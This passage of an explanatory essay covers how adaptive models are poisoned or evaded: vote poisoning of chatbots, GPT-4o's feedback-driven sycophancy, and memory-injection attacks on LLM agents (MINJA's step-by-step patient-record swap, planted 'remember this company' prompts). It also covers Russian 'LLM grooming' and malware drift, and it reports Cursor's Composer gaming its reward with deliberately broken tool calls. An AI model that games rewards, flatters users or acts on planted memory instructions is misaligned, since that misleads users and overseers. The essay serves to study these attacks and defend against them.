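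In the two-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough to produce a statistically significant effect, and the success rate was still 73% after the researchers diluted them with 10,000 ordinary ones. This resembles the finding that about 250 documents can backdoor models of very different sizes. But on a popular chatbot, other users' votes would likely outnumber an attacker's by more than 100 to 1.

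The researchers assume that the provider regularly trains on individual votes, without removing suspicious ones or limiting how much one user counts. The results also depend on the training method. The main ones come from KTO, which treats each vote as a label for one answer. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures fell to about 11% for two choices and 5% for open questions. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase.) The researchers call these effects comparable to KTO's, but they are a good deal weaker. Their general point still holds, because scores on a broad knowledge test barely moved in any of the experiments, and a provider who checked only such scores would not notice the attack.

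### Flattery without an attacker

OpenAI trains on user votes, and in April 2025 this probably contributed to a worse version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the GPT-4o model made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

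The votes may have accurately recorded what users liked, but that was not quite what OpenAI wanted the model to learn, so they could have made GPT-4o more sycophantic without anyone lying. It is hard to tell how much of the damage the votes caused, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier company statement that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

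The company's checks also relied partly on users' approval. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their votes, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The network operators in *ANTIDOTE* had a similar problem when they used a poisoned detector to clean its own training data.

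OpenAI undid the update quickly once it had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the launch, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later. But flattery shows up in all sorts of conversations, whereas a false claim about one company could stay in a model much longer, because few people would ask about it and fewer would know that the answer was wrong.

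The case partly supports the assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*, since OpenAI did use users' votes to train a major chatbot. But the votes were one signal among several, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it filters them or turns them into rewards. An attacker's votes would have to get through that process to affect the model.

### A new model every few hours

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains far more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and she can accept it by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

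0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to make only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, someone who tried to poison Cursor's Tab by accepting bad suggestions could reward only what the model wrote. Her acceptances would also be mixed with those of a huge number of honest programmers. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, 100 malicious acceptances in two hours would be about one in 33,000 suggestions. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a fixed number of bad examples would still be enough at that scale. Jain describes Cursor's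 approach as unusual, because most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. The post describes two ways the training went wrong without an attacker. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as bad examples and the second by changing the reward.

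Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such failures easier to catch, because people who want to get work done will react badly to them. This is reasonable for honest users, but an attacker can choose to react well. Cursor also tests each version for significant regressions before releasing it. These tests should catch general damage but might not cover one insecure habit. If Cursor released a version every five hours and noticed the habit after 30 days, it would have to go back through about 144 versions to find the last clean one, and restoring that version would discard a month of legitimate learning.

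### The wrong patient's records

Memory poisoning corrupts the records a language model looks up, and does not require the model to be retrained. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a database or a web browser. Some agents store each request with the reasoning that followed, and look up the most similar records when a new request arrives. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with no special access can corrupt such a memory just by asking the agent questions, an attack called MINJA.

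Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the records of patient B. She asks about A and adds a plausible reason for looking under B. The agent does so and stores the exchange. She then repeats the question, giving less of the reason each time and relying on the stored exchanges to supply the rest. Eventually the agent's memory contains an ordinary-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves this exchange as an example to imitate.

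In the laboratory, the researchers tested agents for health records, online shopping and general questions, with 10 or 15 attack queries for each target. On average, 98.2% of the attempts put a malicious record into memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the target triggered the attacker's reasoning. The success rate ranged from 57% for attacks that swapped patients to 99% for one of the shopping agents.

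These attacks assume that users share one memory. Dong and colleagues say this is common in existing agents and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. But that setting appears to be about permission to train on people's conversations, which is different from showing one person's memories to another. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks required direct access to the memory or to the victim's agent, which in practice would mean having the user's credentials. A shared memory is more plausible in a hospital where all staff use the same agent.

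*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent with two smaller models. The attack is also much less effective if the memory already contains correct records about the patient.

| Model | Success with an empty memory | Success with six correct records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53% | 0% |

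Only two of the six records were about the patient in question, but they seem to have diluted the effect of the poisoned records, as honest mail did for "invoice" in the spam example. In the main MINJA experiments, the other users' queries never mentioned the target, so the poisoned records had little competition. But the retest probably understates the attack's strength. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and only two attack queries, later four, compared with 15 in the original. Their agent also measured similarity by how many characters differ between two questions, which favoured the correct records because the poisoned ones contained a second patient's number.

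### Memories that copy themselves

An assistant with a private memory is safer from other users, but it still reads other people's text. An email might falsely state that the user wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An assistant without memory that acted on this might leak one invoice, but one that stores the statement as a preference may leak every invoice from then on, even after the email is gone.

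*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tracks a planted instruction through an agent's later sessions. The instruction appears once, in the result of a tool call, before the agent carries on with ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat workspaces, and supports five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Rewriting the instruction to suit a particular memory system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

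The benchmark distinguishes two ways the instruction can survive. The original entry may stay in memory and be retrieved again, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. Or the agent may retrieve the entry, act on it, and store a record of what it did, which they call propagation. Propagation is a small feedback loop, similar to police patrols adding to the crime records that sent them to an area. It also makes the attack harder to undo, because a user who deletes the original entry may leave copies of the instruction in later records.

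*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that eagerly storing and retrieving memories, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities. Storing and retrieving less would reduce the risk but make agents worse at those tasks.

### Instructions behind a button

Companies have already tried to plant memories in assistants that people use every day. Microsoft (2026) reported on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts also include whole passages of marketing copy.

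Microsoft checked 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The count doesn't include buttons that never appeared in an email, so there may be many more. The companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools exist for adding the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get a company cited in AI answers.

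These attempts target products in use, but Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked or how often an assistant followed the instructions. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. The report therefore shows that businesses think the method is worth trying, much like the fake queries that companies sell to influence search suggestions, but it gives little idea of how many recommendations have changed.

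The damage should at least be limited to the person who clicked. In Copilot and most other assistants, she can open a list of saved memories and delete the ones she doesn't recognise, but she has to suspect something first. If she asks for advice on accounting software a month later, she has no obvious reason to connect the answer with a summary she once requested.

### Pages written for chatbots

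A website can influence a chatbot that searches the web through the material it publishes. The Pravda network is a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material, mostly from state media and sympathetic commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites estimates of more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material so that language models will absorb it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of the group say this may be the network's intent.

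Two audits of public chatbots found very different rates at which they repeated false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and otherwise gave no answer (infoDOCKET, 2025). In April, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

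Differences in the questions and scoring probably explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But their own sample of 13 questions is small, and a different set might have given a different percentage.

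Neither percentage measures the network's influence. Pravda mostly republishes stories available elsewhere, so a chatbot can repeat one without having used a Pravda page. In the April audit, only four of the 21 false answers used Pravda links as support. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, usually in answers that did not endorse the claim. Measuring the network's effect would require comparing answers with and without its pages in the search results.

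Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", which are topics with little reliable coverage. All 34 citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions. That test seems too strict, because a propagandist, like Google's engineers with "hiybbprqag", would find it easiest to influence answers on topics that nobody else covers. The researchers themselves note that someone may create a data void artificially. Their results do suggest that few people will see such answers by accident, since a user has to ask about an obscure claim and the chatbot has to present what it finds as true.

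The two audits also can't show how much Pravda material has entered the models' weights. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search. Blocking the site would prevent that, but it would not remove false claims the model had already learned in training. For this reason, the developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, excluded the network's sites from their training data, but they could do so only because investigators had already identified the sites.

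## Are fixed rules safer than adaptive models?

False votes, planted clicks and slowly rising chaff all work by changing what a model has learned, so none of them would have worked on a frozen model. But a frozen model can't learn from accurate data after deployment either, and anyone who finds a way past it can keep using the same method.

### What a department gains by freezing its formula

Data submitted after deployment cannot change a fixed rule, so the rule is also easier to audit. The frozen formula has two inputs, r and s, and an analyst could calculate its forecast for every plausible combination in an afternoon. The results would hold for as long as the formula stayed in use, whereas with monthly refits she would have to repeat the check every month. If a frozen formula gives a strange forecast, the cause must lie in that week's inputs or in the original fit. However, an audit can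 miss a backdoor that someone planted in a neural network before its only training, and freezing the network preserves that backdoor.

But someone has to edit a fixed rule to stop an evasion, and editing brings back some of the danger that freezing the rule was supposed to remove. Suppose an attacker sends false tips week after week until the analyst, tired of pointless patrols, lowers c by hand. The analyst has changed the rule in response to poisoned data, as the refits did in the search example, though more slowly.

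How much accuracy a frozen model loses to drift depends on what it predicts, and the best measurements come from malware.

### Malware detectors two years on

Malware makers can test their files against antivirus programs through underground services, and according to *Trident* (2026), they often use public tools such as VirusTotal too. An old detector therefore gets worse through both drift and deliberate evasion.

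Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this decline on 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malware. They trained two published detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. The score was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged apps that are malware and R is the share of malware that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

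Earlier studies often mixed apps from all dates, so a detector could train on close relatives of the malware it was tested on. Under those conditions, the two detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones without updates, their scores averaged 0.58 and 0.32. The first detector's main failing was that it let new malware through, missing 3,851 malicious apps over the two years while raising 965 false alarms.

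The researchers then retrained both detectors every month.

| New apps added to the training data | Apps to label over two years | F1, first detector | F1, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Retraining on everything takes a lot of work if people have to label the apps. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labeling the apps in the last row would take 900 days, and labeling those in the 1% row would take nine. Those nine days give the first detector more than half of the possible improvement, because people label the apps it is least certain about.

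This selection could help an attacker. The 1% row adds only about 30 apps a month, so an attacker who worked out which apps leave the detector uncertain could supply several of them while controlling a tiny share of all new apps. Correct labels would not necessarily protect the detector, as the junk messages about invoices showed. But the attacker would have to lower the fully retrained detector's score by 0.24 before freezing it would have been the better choice, so even a fairly successful poisoning attack might do less harm than two years without updates.

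More recent tests show similar declines over longer periods. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports F1 scores of around 90% for the same detector from 2017 to 2019, and 71.43% in 2021. *MARD* describes CL-Malware as updating itself with newly labelled apps, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results. Both papers propose rival detectors, which creates an incentive to emphasise the weaknesses of older ones, but their results agree with those of Pendlebury and colleagues, who had no detector to promote.

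Some frozen systems stay accurate for longer. *Moirae*'s own system of AI agents, which needed no training on malware samples, stayed at roughly 87% to 92% accuracy for all five years. But if its underlying AI models learned from material written after 2021, the system was never really out of date during the test.

Refitting only when a drift detector finds a change is a possible compromise. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared this with never retraining and with retraining at regular intervals, in 400 experiments on four types of classifier. One of their drift detectors learns what typical files look like and then tracks the ratio

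r = number of unusual files / number of typical files

A large enough change in r, the ratio of unusual to typical files in a batch, triggers a refit. Across the experiments, refitting on demand was far more accurate than never refitting and only slightly less accurate than refitting regularly, and it required fewer refits than the regular schedule. Calculating r requires no labels, but an attacker can easily influence it. If a batch contains 950 typical files and 50 unusual ones, adding 50 more unusual files doubles r.

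Retraining on new malware does not necessarily make a detector harder to evade. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes adapting to drift and resisting evasion as largely independent goals. Attackers with full knowledge of detectors hardened against evasion succeeded 0.1% of the time, but this rose to 19.4% after the detectors also received ordinary updates for drift. Retraining on both new samples and evasive ones kept the rate at 0.6%. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

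### A pass mark that expects cheating

The designer of a fixed rule can try to allow for evasion in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier. Contestant, who knows something about it, may change his input at a cost before Jury classifies him. Jury wants its decisions to be right for the original input.

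Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 600 on a test. Passing is worth 50 to every applicant, and each faked point subtracts 1 from that. An applicant with a true score of 590 can fake ten points and come out 40 ahead. One with 550 would break even, and one with 549 would lose 1. If those who break even also fake, everyone with a true score of 550 or more passes.

The university can restore the original selection by raising the mark to 650. An applicant can still fake at most 50 points, so only those with a true score of 600 or more can reach it. But applicants between 600 and 649, who deserve to pass, now have to fake between 1 and 50 points, and any who refuse will be rejected. If there is one applicant at every score, the total number of faked points stays at 1,275, but they are now faked by applicants who should pass instead of applicants who should fail.

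To set the new mark, the university also has to know how much it costs applicants to fake points. Suppose a tutor lowers the cost to 0.4 per point for some applicants, so that they can fake up to 125. At a mark of 650, tutored applicants can pass with a true score of 525. To keep out every tutored applicant below 600, the university would have to raise the mark to 725, but applicants without a tutor would then need a true score of 675. No single mark can therefore admit everyone with a true score of at least 600 and keep out everyone below it.

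Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for separable costs, which are, broadly, costs that split into one part for where a person ends up and another for where she started, like the final and original scores in the example. Without this structure, the problem can become very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no fast method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve. This hardly matters for a single pass mark, because the university could try every mark.

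### Who reacts to whom

In this game, the university commits to a mark and the applicants respond. Refitting the mark to last year's applicants can make it worse. Suppose the university again starts at 600, faking costs everyone 1 per point, and coursework later shows which admitted students were qualified. In the first year, all applicants with true scores from 550 to 600 appear at exactly 600. Nearly all of them were unqualified, so the university raises the mark to 601. The next year, applicants with true scores from 551 up to 601 fake scores of 601.

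The mark rises by one point a year until it reaches 625. By then, 26 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants are bunched at the mark, so excluding them would appear to do slightly more harm than good. The university stops there and admits 25 unqualified applicants every year, although a single jump to 650 would have kept them all out. At each refit, the university chose the best mark for the latest data without considering how applicants would react to it.

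*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic et al., 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. A university that changes its admission mark once a year leads, because applicants have months to adjust. The applicants lead if they have to choose a preparation course a year ahead and the university sets the mark after seeing their scores. If the course gives everyone 30 undeserved points, the university sets the mark at 630 and nobody gains. Applicants who foresee this will not pay for the course. The university then admits the same people as it would with a mark of 650, without anyone spending money on undeserved points.

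Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can prefer this reversed order in standard learning problems, and that a decision-maker can bring about either order by choosing how often to update. One of their proofs covers logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. In that model, people who do not qualify are never worse off leading when they all shift their inputs in the same way, up to a fixed limit.

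The reversed order works less well if applicants don't all raise their scores by the same amount. Suppose only those with true scores from 550 to 599 take a course that adds 50 points. Every score from 600 to 649 then belongs to one qualified and one unqualified applicant, and any mark between 600 and 650 misclassifies 50 applicants. Announcing a mark of 650 in advance would have separated the two groups if the qualified applicants were willing to take the course too.

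Updating a model frequently can make slow probing useless to attackers. But a model that reacts quickly also lets attackers make the first move, and an attacker who knows how the model will react can use that to poison it.

Even with honest data, refitting can take a long time to settle on a stable rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulates people who adjust three behaviours in response to a published rule. The behaviour that best predicted the right decision was also the easiest to fake. An ordinary rule had a mean squared error of 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 after people reacted to it.

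| Rule, after people have reacted to it | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 3,961 |
| After one refit | 626 |
| After three refits | 4.4 |
| After 100 refits | 2.1 |
| Rule designed for manipulation | 1.9 |

These refits used all the data from earlier rounds. When the researchers used only the latest round, the rule kept switching between a high and a low weight on the easily faked behaviour. They chose the example to show how standard methods can fail, so the size of the first error doesn't indicate how large such errors usually are. Three refits removed more than 99% of that error, but people judged by the first two rules would have received very bad decisions. If nobody cheats, the rule designed for manipulation has an error of 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary rule.

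### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method on real people. Many Kenyans borrow money through apps that base lending decisions on how they use their phones, and some borrowers learn which behaviour raises their borrowing limit. The researchers could not legally lend money, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid people according to its predictions. In the study, 1,557 people installed the app at a research centre in Nairobi.

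For a single behaviour, the method works as follows. A rule pays β for each additional call. Making Δ more calls than usual brings in βΔ but costs the person ½kΔ² in effort, where k measures how hard the behaviour is to change. She does best with

Δ = β / k

An ordinary fit looks for the α and β that minimise Σ(yᵢ − α − βxᵢ)², where yᵢ is the right payment and xᵢ is the person's natural behaviour. The robust version replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule will cause:

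minimise Σ(yᵢ − α − β(xᵢ + β/kᵢ))²

If k were the same for everyone, all participants would shift equally and a lower α would cancel the shift, just as a pass mark of 630 cancelled the effect of the course that gave everyone 30 points. The damage comes from differences in k between people. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that participants at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

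In the first weeks of the study, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. The researchers then paid them for single behaviours, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening, to estimate each k. In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), participants with a disclosed rule saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see how much a given number of calls or texts would earn.

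The two rules for income were as follows, in US cents.

| Behaviour | Estimated k | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outgoing call | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each outgoing text | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each incoming text | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

Outgoing texts are about 17 times easier to change than calls. By the formula for Δ, the ordinary rule should make a typical participant send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust rule about three fewer. The robust rule therefore relies mainly on calls.

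The next table gives the typical (root mean square) error of the payments in dollars. The rows for all targets combine income, intelligence and general phone activity.

| Target and condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, secret | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income, disclosed | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| All targets, secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| All targets, disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust version reduced the error by 13% over all targets and by 5% for income. These results come from 252 person-weeks under ordinary rules and 216 under robust ones, and the income results from only 91 and 74. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining only about 2% of the differences in income between people before anyone had a reason to cheat.

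A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosure worsened the performance of ordinary rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). The advantage of robust rules therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain. Participants also faced each challenge for only a week. Although the researchers had told them in advance how people could change different behaviours, borrowers who face the same rule for months might find easier methods.

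Few organisations could afford such an experiment before they write a rule. Surveys might be a substitute. The 2026 appendix estimates the costs from hypothetical questions and predicts an error of $3.64 for a disclosed income rule, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs and $3.88 for an ordinary rule. These are predictions from the researchers' model, not results from people facing the rule. Future applicants could also mislead the designer in either an experiment or a survey. If they pretend that texts are hard to change, the rule will give texts too much weight.

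### The robbery forecaster under three attacks

A rule like the Kenyan one makes evasion less profitable without learning from anyone's data after deployment. It does not stop predictions from shaping later inputs, and it still goes out of date. Whether a department should freeze its formula therefore depends on how fast crime patterns change and how much of the data an attacker could supply. If robbery patterns change little for years and the department receives few tips, it loses little by freezing the formula and avoids later poisoning. An antivirus company would lose far more by freezing its detector.

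The table shows the three attacks applied to each of the four ways of running the robbery forecasts, assuming that the department does not notice the attack at first.

| Attack | How the department forecasts | What the attacker gains | How long it lasts | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Hand-written rule | Patrols where she wants them, if she files enough false robbery reports | One week per batch of reports, as often as she likes | The sergeant changes the rule |
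| Evasion | Model fitted once | The forecast she wants, through false tips or reports | As long as she keeps sending them | The analyst edits or refits the formula |
| Evasion | Monthly refits | The same | The trick may weaken after the next refit | The refit may do it, but genuine tips also lose weight |
| Evasion | Update after every week | The same | The trick may weaken within a week | The same |
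| Poisoning | Hand-written rule | Nothing, unless the sergeant changes the rule because of her data | Until he changes it back | He checks the reports that misled him |
| Poisoning | Model fitted once | Wrong parameters, but only if she acts before the fit | As long as the formula is in use | The analyst cleans the old records and fits again |
| Poisoning | Monthly refits | Wrong parameters from the next refit on | Up to two years after her last false data, or longer if they affected which later data the department kept | The analyst removes the false data and refits |
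| Poisoning | Update after every week | Wrong parameters within a week, and a chance to adjust her next step | Until honest data reverse the change | The analyst restores an earlier version and replays the honest data |
| Feedback exploitation | Hand-written rule | Patrols whose own finds keep the count at ten | As long as officers find enough | The department stops counting those finds |
| Feedback exploitation | Model fitted once | Patrols whose finds keep r high | The same | The analyst corrects the last four weeks of records |
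| Feedback exploitation | Monthly refits | The same, plus distorted parameters | Up to two years after the loop ends | The analyst corrects the whole training window and refits |
| Feedback exploitation | Update after every week | The same, with the parameters moving every week | Until the loop ends and accurate data reverse the change | The analyst corrects the records, restores an earlier version and replays them |

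## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most of the repairs open to the robbery department begin after somebody has noticed an attack, and by then patrols may have spent months in the wrong district. The department can also act earlier by keeping false data out, limiting how much the model learns from them, or holding back a bad refit before using it to assign patrols. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually a loss of accuracy or speed.

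### Who may send a tip

A limit per source makes an attack only about as expensive as the identities it needs. If the department counts at most one tip per phone number per week, the ten false tips that brought patrols to the example district would require ten phone numbers. That should stop a casual attacker, but the artist who fooled Google Maps had 99 phones with 99 SIM cards, and spammers buy accounts in bulk.

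Asking callers for their names makes false identities harder to create, but it also puts off honest callers who are afraid of a gang. Suppose a district gets 20 honest tips and 10 false ones a week. If a name check removes 8 of the false tips and 12 of the honest ones, the false share falls from 33% to 20%, but the department loses more than half of the honest tips.

The department could also record where each tip came from, when it arrived and which refits used it. Security researchers call this provenance. It doesn't keep false tips out, but if one caller turns out to be lying, the analyst can remove everything that caller sent and fit the formula again. The drawback is that the records identify informants, so a gang would want to get hold of them.

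Dropping an input stops every attack through it. The Mexico City search terms are a good candidate, since anyone can inflate them and they added little accuracy. Tips are harder to give up, because a rise from 20 to 60 tips adds 4 to the robbery forecast and may be the department's only early warning. The analyst can fit the formula with and without tips and compare the errors on weeks she held back. But if someone has already sent false tips in quiet weeks, tips will look useless in that comparison, and the department might drop a good input.

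### The median and the surge

Some false data will get in anyway. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. If nine honest readings of the same quantity are all 10 and an attacker adds two readings of 100, the mean rises to 26.4. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is still 10, and it would stay there until the attacker had planted as many readings as the honest sources supplied.

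Honest readings usually vary, which lets the attacker move the median a little. If the nine honest readings are the whole numbers from 6 to 14, two planted readings of 100 move the median from 10 to 11. She can push the median towards the edge of the honest range, but she needs to control about half of the data to push it further.

In the robbery formula, the department could replace r, the four-week average, with a four-week median. Eight false reports in one week would then leave r at 10 instead of raising it to 12, and no patrols would go out. But the median also delays the response to a real surge. If robberies jump from 10 to 20 a week, the average reaches 12.5 after the first week and the forecast passes 12. The median is still 10, so the patrols arrive a week late.

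An attacker who knows about the median can adapt by making four false reports in each of two weeks. The series is then 10, 10, 14, 14, whose median is 12. She needs the same eight reports as before and one more week.

Robust statistics depend on the attacker supplying only a minority of the data they are computed from. The limit on how far someone with a small share of the traffic can shift an average depends on the same condition. Robust statistics are also subject to Kearns and Li's bound on what any algorithm can guarantee.

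### Testing each message before learning from it

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked because the filter learned from every message it received. Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before the filter learned from it, a defence they call Reject On Negative Impact. They drew 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from the existing mail. They then trained one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and counted how many more mistakes the second one made on the test messages. They repeated this with five different draws and rejected the message if the average harm was large.

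The small training sets matter because a single attack message does a lot of harm among 21 messages but little measurable harm among 10,000. Each dictionary message reduced the number of good messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages. Any cutoff between those two numbers caught all the attack messages without a false alarm.

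The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and some ordinary messages would probably exceed 4.4 if they tested a few thousand instead of 120. The test also requires at least five small training runs per message, or 50,000 for an inbox of 10,000. That is feasible for SpamBayes, which only counts words, but not for a model that takes days to train.

The defence failed against the focused attack, which tries to block one future message, such as a rival's bid. Tests on old mail do not reveal the harm, because the targeted email has not arrived yet. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect any targeted attack, because it hardly changes. The company could add imitation bids to its test mail, but it would have to guess what an attacker wanted to block.

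Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of good mail and spam together, so it might change the scores without changing the order of the messages. They trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds for "good" and "spam". Good mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", so somebody would have had to sort it by hand.

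### Filters that the attacker has planned for

A less demanding approach is to discard data that look unusual and train on the rest. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters on linear classifiers. Two drop examples that lie far from the centre of their class, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class centres. A third drops examples that an initial model fits badly, a fourth drops those that depart from the main patterns in the data, and the fifth drops those far from their nearest neighbours.

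These filters stopped all the older attacks that the researchers tried, but the researchers then designed three new attacks that got past them. With poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection and from 12% to 29% in classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to beat. Koh and colleagues' version measures each example's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If an attacker plants six identical examples, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so all six look normal. Small clusters have less effect on filters based on class centres, so the attacker instead looks for the most damaging examples that will pass the filter.

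That search is slow because the attacker would have to retrain the model to evaluate every candidate. One of the new attacks therefore works backwards. The attacker first picks a model that fits the training data well but makes many errors on new data, then looks for examples that would lead the defender's training to that model. The resulting model fits the poisoned examples too, so discarding badly fitted data does not remove them.

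The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and nobody read the examples she planted. A real attacker would presumably lack some of these advantages and do less damage.

The invented search index provides a small example of such an attack. Suppose the department drops every week with an index above 50, the highest value in its clean records. This filter removes the false week at 70, which took 3,000 extra searches and could by itself make the refitted formula miss a surge. But the attacker can still raise the index to exactly 50, which takes only 1,000 extra searches. After six such weeks with 100 crimes each, the forecast for an index of 70 falls from 115 to 109.5, just below the 110 that triggers patrols.

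The filter has doubled the number of searches and stretched the attack from one week to six. It also limits the damage, because no number of false weeks at 50 can push the slope below 0.25. However, it would also discard a real surge, so the model could never learn from the weeks that matter most to the police.

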